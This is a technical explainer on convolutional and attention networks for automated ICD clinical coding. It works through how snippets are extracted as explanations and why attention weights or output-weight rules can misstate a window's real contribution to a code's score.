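# Convolutional filter activations as explanations for clinical code predictions: what highlighted snippets can and cannot show

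## How does a convolutional network assign diagnosis codes to a clinical note?

Clinical coding translates the written record of a patient's care into codes from a standard classification, usually the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization publishes and individual countries adapt. Each ICD code stands for one diagnosis or, in some national versions, one procedure. In the ninth revision, for instance, code 428.20 means "systolic heart failure, unspecified". A hospital attaches a list of these codes to every stay. According to *Automated clinical coding* (Dong, Falis and colleagues, 2022), the lists are used for comparable statistics across hospitals and years, for health planning, for epidemiology and, in the United States, mainly for billing.

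Coding by hand is slow, and since about 2017 researchers have trained deep neural networks to propose codes from the note's text. Some of these systems show a few consecutive words from the note beside each proposed code as the reason for it. Whether such a snippet justifies the code and whether the network relied on it can have different answers because of how the network gets from words to codes.

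### Who assigns the codes, and why they want to see the text

Trained specialists called clinical coders, not the treating doctors, usually choose the codes. In the United States they use ICD-10-CM, which has around 70,000 diagnosis codes. Its rulebook, the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026) from the federal health agencies CMS and NCHS, is 121 pages long. The coder looks up a term in an alphabetical index and then verifies the candidate code in a structured list of all codes. *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) uses sepsis to show why the index matters. Sepsis appears in several chapters of the classification, and the right code may be A22.7 if the cause is anthrax or T81.44 if the sepsis followed a procedure.

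Coding an inpatient case takes about half an hour, according to an estimate cited by Motzfeldt and colleagues. In *Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) give 32 to 34 minutes for a coder in a Chinese hospital, while Dong and colleagues give 7 to 8 minutes in Scotland. Average coding accuracy in the UK was around 83%, with individual studies ranging from 50% to 98%, and a 2020 survey of Chinese hospitals found 66.6% accuracy for diagnoses.

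Under American rules, a diagnosis code rests on "the provider's diagnostic statement that the condition exists", not on the clinical criteria behind the diagnosis. So when a program proposes a code, the coder needs to find where a doctor states the condition and read enough around it to rule out phrases like "no evidence of" or "family history of". The usual input to these programs is the discharge summary, which sums up a hospital stay and averages about 1,500 words in the data most studies use. If the program shows the right passage beside the code, the coder can check that passage instead of rereading the whole summary to find it.

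### Training data that never point to a passage

Most of the research on this task has used MIMIC-III, an open database of de-identified hospital records. According to *Mimic-IV-ICD* (2023), it covers patients admitted to critical care at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2001 to 2012. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues prepared a version that became a standard benchmark in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (2018). They used 47,724 discharge summaries from 36,998 patients for training, 1,632 for validation and 3,372 for testing, and kept all of a patient's stays in the same set. The notes have 8,922 different ICD-9 codes, roughly 6,900 for diagnoses and 2,000 for procedures. The average note has 15.9 codes.

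The database records codes for the whole hospital stay, so nothing links code 428.20 to the line of the note that mentions heart failure. The network has to learn which words go with which code from thousands of notes, and it gives more weight to words that appear often in notes with the code and rarely in notes without it. The name of the disease fits this pattern, but so may a drug that doctors prescribe for it or a phrase common on one ward. Dong and colleagues therefore warn that the text such systems highlight mostly indicates association, not causality.

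The lists of codes also have gaps. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding*, noted that MIMIC-III's codes had not undergone a second validation and found that the most frequent ones were under-coded by up to 35%. Training treats a missing code as one that does not apply, so it penalizes the network for some correct predictions.

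Preprocessing removes or changes some of the text before the network receives it. Mullenbach and colleagues lowercased everything, cut each note off after 2,500 tokens (words or word-like units), and replaced any token found in fewer than three training notes with a placeholder. They also removed tokens that contain no letters, such as "500", but kept those like "250mg". This can remove clinically important numbers. One of their example passages reads "systolic dysfunction with ef of seen on recent echo". The missing number is the ejection fraction, which measures how much of its blood the heart pumps out with each beat.

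### From words to a probability, step by step

The main example here is CAML (Convolutional Attention for Multi-Label classification), which Mullenbach and colleagues built and compared with a simpler convolutional network. Both networks first use a lookup table to replace each of the note's $N$ words with its embedding, a vector of 100 numbers. This turns the note into a sequence $x_1, \dots, x_N$. The embeddings' starting values come from word2vec, a method that gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts.

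A filter is a learned set of weights that slides over this sequence, $k$ words at a time. For the window that begins at word $n$, filter $j$ gives one number, its activation:

$$h_{n,j} = g\Big(\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} w_{j,i} \cdot x_{n+i} + b_j\Big)$$

Here $w_{j,i}$ is the filter's weight vector for the $i$-th place in the window, $b_j$ is a constant, and $g$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Padding the ends of the note with zeros gives as many windows as words. With $d_c$ filters, each position has a vector $h_n$ of $d_c$ activations, and these vectors form a $d_c \times N$ table $H$ for the whole note.

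For a given note, the network uses the same filters, and so computes the same $H$, for all 8,922 codes. It must then reduce $H$, whose size changes with the note's length, to a single number for each code.

The simpler network does this by max pooling, which keeps only each filter's highest activation in the document:

$$v_j = \max_n h_{n,j}$$

The result is one vector $v$ for the note, and the network predicts every code from this vector alone. The vector does not depend on where in the note each filter's highest activation occurred, or on how many other windows had activations nearly as high.

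CAML replaces the maximum with per-label attention, a separate set of weights over the document's positions for each code. Every code $\ell$ has its own learned vector $u_\ell$. The network multiplies it with the activations at each position and passes the results through the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them add up to one:

$$\alpha_{\ell,n} = \frac{\exp(u_\ell \cdot h_n)}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} \exp(u_\ell \cdot h_m)}, \qquad v_\ell = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \alpha_{\ell,n}\, h_n$$

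The vector $v_\ell$ is thus an average of the activations, weighted differently for heart failure than for pneumonia.

A second learned vector for each code, $\beta_\ell$, then turns the average into the code's score $s_\ell$ (also known as a logit), and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$s_\ell = \beta_\ell \cdot v_\ell + b_\ell, \qquad \hat{y}_\ell = \sigma(s_\ell) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_\ell}}$$

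The max-pooling network uses the same formula with the shared $v$ in place of $v_\ell$. A system proposes every code whose probability exceeds a threshold.

For CAML, putting the definition of $v_\ell$ into the score gives a form that is useful for thinking about explanations:

$$s_\ell = b_\ell + \sum_{n=1}^{N} \alpha_{\ell,n}\,(\beta_\ell \cdot h_n)$$

Each term of the sum is one position's contribution, the amount it adds to or subtracts from the score. It is the product of the attention weight $\alpha_{\ell,n}$, which depends on the vector $u_\ell$, and $\beta_\ell \cdot h_n$, which uses a different vector, $\beta_\ell$. Training adjusts the two vectors separately.

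Suppose a note has only three windows, with $u_\ell \cdot h_n$ equal to 2.08, 0 and 0. The attention weights are then 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If $\beta_\ell \cdot h_n$ is 3, −1 and −1, the windows contribute 2.4, −0.1 and −0.1 to the score. With $b_\ell$ equal to −1, the score is 1.2 and the probability is 0.77. If the 3 were 0.5 instead, the first window would contribute only 0.4, the score would fall to −0.8, and the probability would fall to 0.31. The attention weights are the same in both cases, so they cannot by themselves explain the difference.

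Training compares the probabilities with the hospital's codes, where $y_\ell$ is 1 if the stay has code $\ell$ and 0 if not, and adjusts all the weights so as to lower the loss:

$$L = -\sum_{\ell} \big[\, y_\ell \log \hat{y}_\ell + (1-y_\ell)\log(1-\hat{y}_\ell) \,\big]$$

The filters learn only from the loss on the predicted codes. With max pooling, a correction reaches a filter only through the window where its activation was highest. With attention, it reaches the filter through every window, though windows with very small weights have little effect. Neither design's loss includes a term for using the right passage, so if a drug name separates notes with a code from notes without it as well as the diagnosis does, the loss does not favor the diagnosis.

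### CAML's size and accuracy

Mullenbach and colleagues used an automated search to choose the number of filters, from 50 to 500, and their width, from 2 to 10 words. The search selected 50 filters of width 10 for CAML and 500 filters of width 4 for the max-pooling network. Three of those four values are at the edge of the permitted range, so a wider search might have selected values outside it. The max-pooling network unsurprisingly has more filters, because it has to fit the information relevant to all 8,922 codes into one shared vector, whereas CAML can form a separate average for each code. CAML is also the smaller network, with 6.14 million adjustable parameters against 9.86 million. About 5.2 million of CAML's parameters are word embeddings, and only 50,000 are in the filters.

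The usual measure of accuracy is micro-F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of proposed codes that are correct) and recall (the share of correct codes that the system proposed). It is calculated over all pairs of a note and a code, with each pair counted as a separate yes-or-no decision. On the test notes, CAML scored 0.539 and the max-pooling network 0.419. A logistic regression on single words, ignoring their order, scored 0.272. Of the eight codes CAML ranked highest for a note, 71% were correct on average.

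The networks did far worse on rare codes. Macro-F1, which averages the F1 of all codes with equal weight, was 0.088 for CAML and 0.042 for the max-pooling network. For comparison, Mullenbach and colleagues calculated that a hypothetical system that predicted the 500 most common codes perfectly, and no others, would have a micro-F1 of 0.842 but a macro-F1 of only 0.052.

CAML's lead over max pooling depends on the setting. On the 50 most frequent codes, the max-pooling network scored slightly higher, at 0.625 against 0.614. In *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained both networks on a cleaner split of MIMIC-III that excludes codes occurring fewer than ten times in training. CAML's lead on the full code set was then 6.7 points instead of 12.

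The attention weights also supply a snippet for each code. A physician who compared snippets from four methods rated CAML's "highly informative" more often than the others'. The rating reflects the physician's opinion of the text and does not show what produced the score.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Researchers call these two properties plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how far a person accepts an explanation as good evidence for the code, and faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. Assessing each one requires different evidence. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) applies both to ICD coding.

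To measure plausibility, one compares the snippet with evidence spans, the words that a professional coder marked in the note as justifying the code, or asks a clinician for a judgement. The network need not be running at all. To measure faithfulness, one has to change the input and run the network again. Li and colleagues use two such measures. With $P$ for the quality of the predictions, $x$ for the full note and $r$ for the highlighted words:

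$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = P(x) - P(x \text{ without } r), \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = P(x) - P(r \text{ alone})$$

If the network relied on the highlighted words, the code's predicted probability should fall a lot when those words are removed and only a little when they are the only words kept. A faithful explanation therefore has a high comprehensiveness score, which measures the first drop, and, despite the name, a low sufficiency score, which measures the second.

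A hypothetical note includes the line "history of type 2 diabetes mellitus" and, further down, a medication list with metformin, a common diabetes drug. A network proposes the code for type 2 diabetes and displays the history line. Any coder would accept that line as support, because it is the provider's statement that coding rules require. Suppose that deleting the line lowers the predicted probability only from 0.94 to 0.93, but deleting just "metformin" lowers it to 0.20. The line is then a plausible explanation but not a faithful one, because the score came almost entirely from the drug name.

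The code is correct for this patient. But if the next patient takes metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome and has no diabetes, the network will probably propose the diabetes code again. A reviewer who had concluded from the earlier snippet that the network relies on stated diagnoses would have no reason to expect this error.

An explanation can also be accurate but unconvincing. In one published example, CAML's snippet for systolic heart failure was about a leaking mitral valve, and the physician did not mark it as informative. The snippet may still show accurately where the network's score came from. If it does, it is more useful for finding faults in the network than a convincing snippet that does not show this.

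### What came after convolutional networks

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, overtook convolutional networks in accuracy. PLM-ICD, from 2022, replaces the embeddings and filters with a transformer pretrained on biomedical text, and keeps a per-label attention layer much like CAML's. Next came large language models, which generate the codes as text instead of computing a score for each one. Wang and colleagues compared all these approaches on the same data. The table gives the micro-F1 scores in percent on the full code sets of MIMIC-III and its successor MIMIC-IV, which uses ICD-10.

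| System | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling network | 44.2 | 46.8 |
| CAML | 50.9 | 54.6 |
| PLM-ICD | 59.7 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-4B (a small language model), best prompt | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-4B after further training on coded notes | 56.6 | 58.7 |

Prompting a small language model to assign diagnosis codes is almost useless, but training it on coded notes brings it nearly level with PLM-ICD. In *Beyond ICD Codes*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got the same model to score 57.7 on MIMIC-III and 59.5 on MIMIC-IV with rare codes included. Their model generates short identifiers that start the same way for related diseases, and a table converts these into ICD codes.

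Much larger models with access to the coding manuals do best on rare diagnoses. In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared PLM-ICD with several such models on 150 MIMIC-IV notes. For codes with at most 100 training examples, PLM-ICD had a micro-F1 of 0.227, while a fixed workflow built around the language model Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.560. For codes with more than 1,000 examples, PLM-ICD scored higher, with 0.656 compared to 0.607. The workflow scored below 0.03 on a separate set of injury and external-cause codes, where the rules require several linked codes at once. No system did best in every test, and Yock and colleagues caution that newer models may change the results.

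People still review the output of these models. Motzfeldt and colleagues judge that no existing approach is ready to replace human coders, and argue for tools that assist them. PLM-ICD uses CAML's attention layer, so it is also unclear whether its highlighted snippets show why it assigned a code. *Artificial intelligence for automated ICD-10 coding*, a systematic review, says it is still debated whether attention weights reflect the actual decision process.

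With language models, the gap between a good quotation and the real basis for a code may be even wider. The system that Motzfeldt and colleagues built first copies out passages that might justify a code, and only then looks for codes. This ties the text to the answer more closely than attention does, but the later steps receive the whole note again, so the quoted passage may not be what determined the code. Motzfeldt and colleagues also don't trust the model's written reasoning as a record of how it reached its answer, and call such reasoning unfaithful in current models. Li and colleagues gave a language model notes together with codes that the hospital had already assigned, and asked it to mark the supporting text. Its passages agreed with human annotators' far better than the attention of CAML or PLM-ICD did, but because the model was given the codes, the passages don't show how any person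 or system arrived at them.

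## How is a text snippet extracted and presented as the reason for a code?

CAML and the max-pooling network output only a probability for each code. A separate procedure extracts the snippet after the prediction. It searches the network's intermediate values, picks a position in the note and copies the words at that position. This procedure doesn't affect the prediction, and different procedures can pick different words for the same prediction.

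### Choosing a position

With max pooling, the search goes backwards from the pooled vector $v$. Each $v_j$ is filter $j$'s highest activation in the note, so it comes from a window at a particular position:

$$a_j = \arg\max_n h_{n,j}$$

Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) point out in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* that windows where no filter reaches its maximum have no influence on the decision. With 500 filters and a note of 1,500 words, this step discards at least 1,000 windows.

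The windows that remain are the same for every code, because the pooling doesn't depend on the code. Only the output weights $\beta_\ell$ differ. Mullenbach and colleagues therefore gave each position an importance for code $\ell$ by adding up that code's output weights over the filters that peaked there:

$$I_{\ell,n} = \sum_{j\,:\,a_j = n} \beta_{\ell,j}$$

They then displayed the position with the highest total. Call this the output-weight rule.

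With attention, the network has already computed a weight $\alpha_{\ell,n}$ for every position and code, so the procedure takes the position with the largest weight for the code and doesn't need to trace anything back. Hu and Teng (2021), in *An Explainable CNN Approach for Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Text*, do the same in a version of CAML with 500 filters instead of 50, and treat that position as the most important one for the code.

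Some position always has the largest weight, so the procedure returns a snippet for any code, including those to which the network gave a probability near zero. A snippet's existence is therefore not evidence that the network had any basis for the code. In Hu and Teng's test, the original CAML had zero precision on code 276.1, which covers hyponatremia (low sodium in the blood), but it still produced snippets for that code. One of the two they printed begins "renal failure and small bowel obstruction".

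Mullenbach and colleagues compared these snippets with those from two simpler rules. For the logistic regression, they added up the coefficients of the words in each four-word window and chose the window with the highest total. The other rule uses no trained model. It compares each window with the official description of the code, giving rare words more weight than common ones, and returns the most similar window. It returned no snippet for about 12% of the pairs of notes and codes, because no window had any similarity to the description. A snippet chosen this way depends only on the note and the code's description, and would be the same whichever network made the prediction. It may well be plausible, but it can't be evidence of how any network reached its prediction.

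Activations can also be sorted by filter. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Medical Diagnosis from Admission Notes*, an early clinical example from 2017, lists the ten phrases that most activate each of several filters, such as phrases containing "aortic stenosis". A list like this describes a filter but doesn't explain why a particular note received a particular code.

### Deciding how much text to show

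The search returns a position, and someone must choose how many words around it to show. Mullenbach and colleagues showed four words, with five more on either side for context, fourteen in all. They showed one such snippet per method for each code. They chose four words to imitate the span a human reader would likely mark.

But CAML's filters are ten words wide, so each attention weight belongs to activations computed from ten words, and a four-word core leaves out six of them. The context words around the core can include those six if the program aligns the snippet correctly, which depends on the padding. LibMultiLabel, a software library that includes a re-implementation of CAML, adds half a filter's width of padding at each end of the note. With ten-word filters, the activation at position $n$ then covers the five words before word $n$, word $n$ itself and the four words after it. A fourteen-word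 snippet whose core starts at word $n$ contains all ten. If a program instead displayed ten words starting at word $n$, it would show five words that went into the activation and five that didn't.

Filter width also affects how easy a snippet is to judge. For the hyponatremia code, one snippet from Hu and Teng's network, whose filters span four words, was "hyponatremia and possible initiation of chemotherapy". One from CAML was "peritonitis renal failure and ileus on the floor the patient was followed by". A reader would have to guess which condition in the CAML snippet mattered, even if the snippet had been for a code that CAML predicts well.

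Other systems use different formats. Li and colleagues describe one that combines filters of several widths, so snippet length can vary, and another that highlights both words and whole sentences. Some color the entire note by attention weight, which requires no cut-off but leaves the reader to interpret the shades.

In their own tests, Li and colleagues ranked single tokens by attention weight and kept either a fixed number or a fixed percentage. Their main comparison with human annotations used 200 tokens, which they put at 11–16% of the input text. This works for measuring overlap across a dataset, but 200 tokens scattered over a discharge summary would do little to help a coder who wants to check one passage.

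Because the number of words is fixed, the program also always highlights something. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) instead uses a threshold on the score that an explanation method gives to each part of the text. If nothing reaches the threshold, the code has no evidence, which the evaluation counts as a separate category. A blank may be more useful to a coder than a weak snippet, because it is a warning that no passage stood out.

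### What each window contributes under max pooling

The output-weight rule looks reasonable, since a large $\beta_{\ell,j}$ means that filter $j$ matters for the code. But the score, $\beta_\ell \cdot v + b_\ell$, depends on the activations as well. Each filter's pooled activation comes from one position $a_j$, so grouping the terms by position doesn't change the total:

$$s_\ell = b_\ell + \sum_n c_{\ell,n}, \qquad c_{\ell,n} = \sum_{j\,:\,a_j=n} \beta_{\ell,j}\, v_j$$

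Here $c_{\ell,n}$ is the position's exact contribution to the score. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Text Classification Using CNN and Max-pooling*, published this calculation as a procedure that, for each window, keeps the activations that were the highest in the text, sets the others to zero, and multiplies by the output weights. It differs from the output-weight rule only by the factor $v_j$, but that factor can change which window ranks first.

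Suppose a made-up network with four filters is scoring a note for hyponatremia. Two filters are four words wide, and the other two are three words wide. The output weights are $\beta = (2.0,\ 0.5,\ 0.6,\ -1.5)$, the pooled activations are $v = (0.3,\ 0.9,\ 0.9,\ 0.8)$, and the bias $b_\ell$ is 0. Filter 1 peaks at window P, filters 2 and 3 peak at Q, and filter 4 peaks at R.

| Window | Text | Output-weight rule | Contribution |
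|---|---|---|---|
| P | "followed by renal team" | 2.0 | 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.60 |
| Q | "hyponatremia on admission" | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.99 |
| R | "sodium within normal limits" | −1.5 | −1.5 × 0.8 = −1.20 |

The score is 0.60 + 0.99 − 1.20 = 0.39, which gives a probability of 0.60. The output-weight rule displays P, but it should have displayed Q, which added more to the score. A coder who saw "followed by renal team" would probably conclude that the network had picked up a loose association with kidney disease, even though most of the support came from the name of the condition.

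The rule could just as easily make the opposite error. If the two texts were swapped, it would display the diagnosis even though most of the support came from the mention of the renal team. The snippet would be more convincing, but it would misrepresent the basis for the network's prediction just as much.

Neither method displays R, because both select the highest value and R's is negative. R has the largest absolute effect of the three. Without its contribution, the score would be 1.59 and the probability 0.83. A coder deciding whether to accept the code would want to know that the note also records a normal sodium level, and that this lowered the code's score. A program would have to list the most negative contribution next to the most positive one to show this.

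The two methods agree when the pooled activations are all about equal, which may be common. LibMultiLabel's version of CAML computes activations with the tanh function, which never exceeds 1. If a max-pooling network also uses tanh, many of its filters may have a maximum activation close to 1 in a long note. The methods disagree when a filter with a large output weight has only a weak match, like filter 1 in the example. Max-pooling selected window P because no other window in the note activated that filter more. Jacovi and colleagues call such windows accidental and propose a minimum activation for each filter to screen them out.

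The max-pooling network's snippets did worse than CAML's in the physician's ratings. Some of that difference may come from the output-weight rule used to choose the max-pooling network's snippets rather than from the network itself.

### Conditions and complications

The calculation is exact only if a single linear layer connects the pooled vector to the scores. Jacovi and colleagues note that additional nonlinear layers make it much harder to determine how much each filter contributes to each class.

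Contributions add up to the score, not to the probability. A contribution of 0.99 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73 if the rest of the score is 0, but only from 0.95 to 0.98 if the rest is 3. A contribution also doesn't measure the effect of deleting the window, because each filter would then pass on its next-highest activation.

When a phrase appears twice in a note, both copies can produce a filter's maximum activation, because identical windows have identical activations. The procedure that Cheng and colleagues describe keeps every activation equal to the maximum, so both copies get full credit. The contributions then add up to too much, because the network uses the maximum only once. Crediting only the first copy, or splitting the credit between them, gives the correct total.

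Cheng and colleagues warn that their results may be inaccurate when all of a filter's activations are negative, and suggest adding a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without the ReLU, the sum in the formula above still holds, but the filter's contribution has the opposite sign to its output weight. With an output weight of 2.0 and a pooled activation of −0.3, the filter lowers the score by 0.6, while the output-weight rule assigns +2.0 to its position. This case is probably rare in discharge summaries, since one window above zero is enough to prevent it.

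A window's contribution is also the net effect of filters that can support opposite predictions. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a small sentiment network with ten filters applied to a favorable product review. Two filters, one supporting a positive prediction and the other a negative one, both had their highest activation at the words "very well". The first filter's activation was about four times the second's, but both contributed to the result.

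The opposite problem is evidence split across neighboring windows. In a network with ten-word filters, the word "hyponatremia" falls into ten overlapping windows, and different filters may activate most strongly on different ones. An unrelated window that contributes 0.5 to the score would then rank above three adjacent windows that contribute 0.4 each, although those three add 1.2 together.

One way around this is to divide the contributions among single words. Before the nonlinear function $g$ is applied, an activation is a sum with one term per word, so each word's part is known. In an unfavorable review that Jacovi and colleagues analyzed, one filter's activation was highest at "a bad product", where "a" contributed −0.45, "bad" 3.08 and "product" 1.32. Cheng and colleagues convert such numbers into shares, which in this example would be −11%, 78% and 33%. They multiply each share by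 what the filter contributed, then add up a word's results from every window that contains it. Their filters have no nonlinear function. A ReLU would leave the shares of a positive activation unchanged, but with tanh the effect of one word depends on the others in the window, so dividing the activation in proportion is only a convention.

Yuan, Wu and Xiang (2017), in *Task-specific Word Identification from Short Texts Using a Convolutional Neural Network*, use one-word filters and a different formula. They score every word by $\beta_\ell \cdot h_n$, whether or not any filter peaked there, and highlight the top few. Whether this ranks the words correctly depends on the pooling, and they use both maximum and average pooling. If the network averages each filter's activations over the text, each position contributes $\beta_\ell \cdot h_n / N$, so the scores rank the words exactly by their contribution.

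This formula can fail badly with max pooling. Suppose the hyponatremia note has another window with activations of 0.29, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.10, just short of the maximum on the first three filters. The formula gives this window a score of 1.37, higher than any contribution in the table, but its actual contribution is zero.

### Attention weight and contribution

In CAML, position $n$ contributes $\alpha_{\ell,n}\,(\beta_\ell \cdot h_n)$ to the score for code $\ell$, but the usual snippet depends only on the attention weight $\alpha_{\ell,n}$. For example, a note might have two positions with attention weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and values of $\beta_\ell \cdot h_n$ of 0.1 and 2.0. The program highlights the first position, which contributes 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, although the second contributes 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.60. With a bias of 0, the score is 0.67, and the highlighted words account for about a tenth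 of it.

The highlighted words can even lower the code's score. If $\beta_\ell \cdot h_n$ at the first position were −0.5, that position would lower the score by 0.35, but the program would still present it as the reason. Attention weights are always positive, so they can't show whether a position raises or lowers the score.

The same gap exists in attention networks outside medicine. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes a typical design with the same weighted sum and linear output layer as CAML, so the same decomposition applies. In *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, Sun and Lu (2020) analyze two quantities for each word, an attention score for its overall significance, which closely parallels $\alpha_{\ell,n}$, and a polarity score, which closely parallels $\beta_\ell \cdot h_n$.

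Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often the token with the largest attention weight counts against the model's prediction. They removed or masked that token and checked whether the model's confidence in its prediction fell, as it should if the token had supported the prediction. Confidence rose instead in 31% of cases on Yelp reviews and 28% on news articles. The models were convolutional and recurrent networks with attention. They classified texts other than clinical notes into only four or five classes, so the rates for ICD coding could be quite different.

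When Liu and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by its gradient, the error rates fell to 2% and 3%. The gradient here is the rate at which the output changes as that weight changes. For CAML's score it is simple to work out:

$$\frac{\partial s_\ell}{\partial \alpha_{\ell,n}} = \beta_\ell \cdot h_n$$

Attention times gradient is therefore exactly the position's contribution in a network like CAML. This may also help explain an earlier result in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019). Serrano and Smith altered the attention weights in trained text classifiers, and in many cases gradient-based rankings predicted the effect better than the size of the weights did. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

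Computing contributions takes almost no extra computation, since the network already has all the numbers. But LibMultiLabel's CAML code returns only the scores and the attention weights. A developer using that output can highlight the text with the most attention, but would have to change the code to get $\beta_\ell \cdot h_n$.

The decomposition is less clear-cut for attention than for max pooling, partly because the attention weights depend on each other. In the example with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the first position adds 0.07 to the score but also takes up weight that would otherwise go to the second. If the second position had all the weight, the score would be 2.0 instead of 0.67.

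The other is the treatment of the bias. Because the weights add up to one, $b_\ell$ can be moved inside the sum, so that each position contributes $\alpha_{\ell,n}(\beta_\ell \cdot h_n + b_\ell)$. With a bias of −1, the two contributions would then be −0.63 and 0.30. If the bias stays separate, as in the definition used so far, they are 0.07 and 0.60. The score is −0.33 either way, but the first position's contribution changes sign. A system that labels passages as for or against a code should state which convention it uses.

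In a convolutional network, each position corresponds to a definite set of words, because $h_n$ depends only on the words in its window. PLM-ICD's attention layer allows the same sum, but the model uses a transformer to compute each $h_n$ from a much longer stretch of text, so a large contribution at the word "hyponatremia" may come partly from words elsewhere in the note.

*The Anatomy of Evidence* applies AttInGrad to a modified PLM-ICD. AttInGrad multiplies each token's attention weight by the magnitude of the token's input vector times its gradient. In earlier tests, it did better on both faithfulness and plausibility than other gradient-based methods and methods that alter the input. But a magnitude is never negative, so AttInGrad discards the gradient's sign. It could therefore rank "sodium within normal limits" highly for a hyponatremia code, and the display would present the phrase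 as evidence for that code.

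## Does each filter stand for one clinical phrase?

Contributions show how much each window added to a code's score, but not what the filters respond to. If each filter responded to a single clinical phrase, a developer could label every filter once and include those labels in every explanation. A coder would then learn that a "hyponatremia filter" supported code 276.1, not just that some window did. Hu and Teng argue that convolutional coding networks do work this way, but researchers who examined filters directly, mostly outside medicine, found that filters did not match single phrases so neatly.

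### The claim and the experiment behind it

Hu and Teng start from how a person codes a note, by looking for phrases that justify each code. They treat phrases with almost the same meaning, such as "large mucus plug" and "big mucus plug", as one phrase. The embeddings of "large" and "big" are close together, so both phrases produce similar activations in a filter. Because phrases with different meanings rarely have similar embeddings, Hu and Teng infer that a filter can activate strongly for only one phrase.

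They then divide the phrases into generic ones, which help with many codes, and non-generic ones, which help with one or a few. "Experience fever" is generic because fever accompanies many diagnoses. "Endotracheal intubation" is non-generic because it is informative for code 96.04, the insertion of a breathing tube, and for hardly any other code in their test. Each code may need several non-generic phrases, so these soon outnumber the generic ones. On this view, the network needs about as many filters as there are phrases, and Hu and Teng expect the full code set to require tens of thousands. Since very wide networks also learn overlapping filters, they propose grouping the codes and training a separate network for each group.

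SWAM (Shallow and Wide Attention convolutional Mechanism) has a single convolutional layer with 500 filters, followed by either CAML's per-label attention or max pooling.

Hu and Teng tested the idea on the 50 most frequent codes in MIMIC-III, with 8,067 discharge summaries for training and 1,730 for testing. With 50 filters, the attention network had zero precision on five codes: hyponatremia (276.1), tobacco use disorder (305.1), history of tobacco use (V15.82), depressive disorder (311) and unspecified anemia (285.9). With 500 filters, the first four had an average precision of 0.53. Unspecified anemia stayed at zero, which Hu and Teng attributed to something other than the number of filters.

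Zero precision can mean that the network was wrong every time it proposed the code, or that it never proposed the code, since evaluation software usually reports zero in that case too. Hu and Teng don't say which happened. If the network never proposed the code, it may still have ranked it fairly high in the right notes, but below the threshold.

They attribute the failure of these particular codes to the order in which phrases come up in training. Once a filter has learned a phrase, the loss discourages further change, so a narrow network has no filters left for later phrases. To check this, they reshuffled the training notes with a different random seed and retrained both networks. In the narrow network, hyponatremia, tobacco use disorder and depressive disorder recovered, but pure hypercholesterolemia (272.0) and previous coronary bypass surgery (V45.81) fell to zero. History of tobacco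 use and unspecified anemia failed both times. In the wide network, unspecified anemia was again the only failure.

So 50 filters can be enough for hyponatremia, depending on the training run. This is consistent with a limit on how much a narrow network can represent. But that limit would exist whether each filter stood for one phrase or several, so the reshuffle doesn't favor the one-phrase account over the alternatives. A single reshuffle also can't separate the effect of note order from ordinary variation between training runs, especially if the new seed changed the network's starting weights too.

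### What the hyponatremia snippets can show

Hu and Teng also printed snippets for the hyponatremia code from two randomly chosen notes. The wide network's snippets were "dehydration and increased abd" and "hyponatremia and possible initiation of chemotherapy". The narrow network's were the two passages about renal failure quoted earlier. They conclude that the wide network had learned the word "hyponatremia", which a single filter can detect, and that this proves the source of the difference in performance.

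The snippets can't support a conclusion about single filters, because the network chose them by attention weight. That weight depends on a sum over all the filters:

$$u_\ell \cdot h_n = \sum_{j=1}^{500} u_{\ell,j}\, h_{n,j}$$

A large total at "hyponatremia" could come from one filter with a very high activation or from forty with moderate ones. Hu and Teng don't report activations for individual filters, so we can't tell from their experiment which is the case.

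The dehydration snippet also doesn't fit their account well. Dehydration and low sodium often occur together, but the terms don't mean the same thing, so by Hu and Teng's definition they are different phrases and should have different filters. Perhaps they do, but it is equally possible that one filter responds to both.

The journal version's author contributions credit one person with a human evaluation of the explanations, but the article doesn't say who judged these snippets or give any criteria or totals. The only other sign of an evaluation is that the journal version bolds "dehydration" and "hyponatremia" as "evaluated as informative", whereas the preprint bolds only "hyponatremia".

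### More than the number of filters changed

Both versions of the article state that the two networks differ only in their number of filters. In the preprint, however, the narrow network is the original CAML. The journal version calls it "narrow-SWAM" but reports the same failing codes, the same average of 0.53 and the same snippets, so it is very likely the same network under a new name.

If so, the models differed in more than the number of filters. CAML's filters are ten words wide, while SWAM's are four. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, probably differed too. Mullenbach and colleagues chose 0.0001 for CAML on the full code set and then adjusted it by hand for the 50 codes, while Hu and Teng used 0.001. Mullenbach and colleagues also stopped training when precision among the eight top-ranked codes no longer improved, whereas Hu and Teng waited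 until macro-F1, which is more sensitive to neglected codes, stopped improving.

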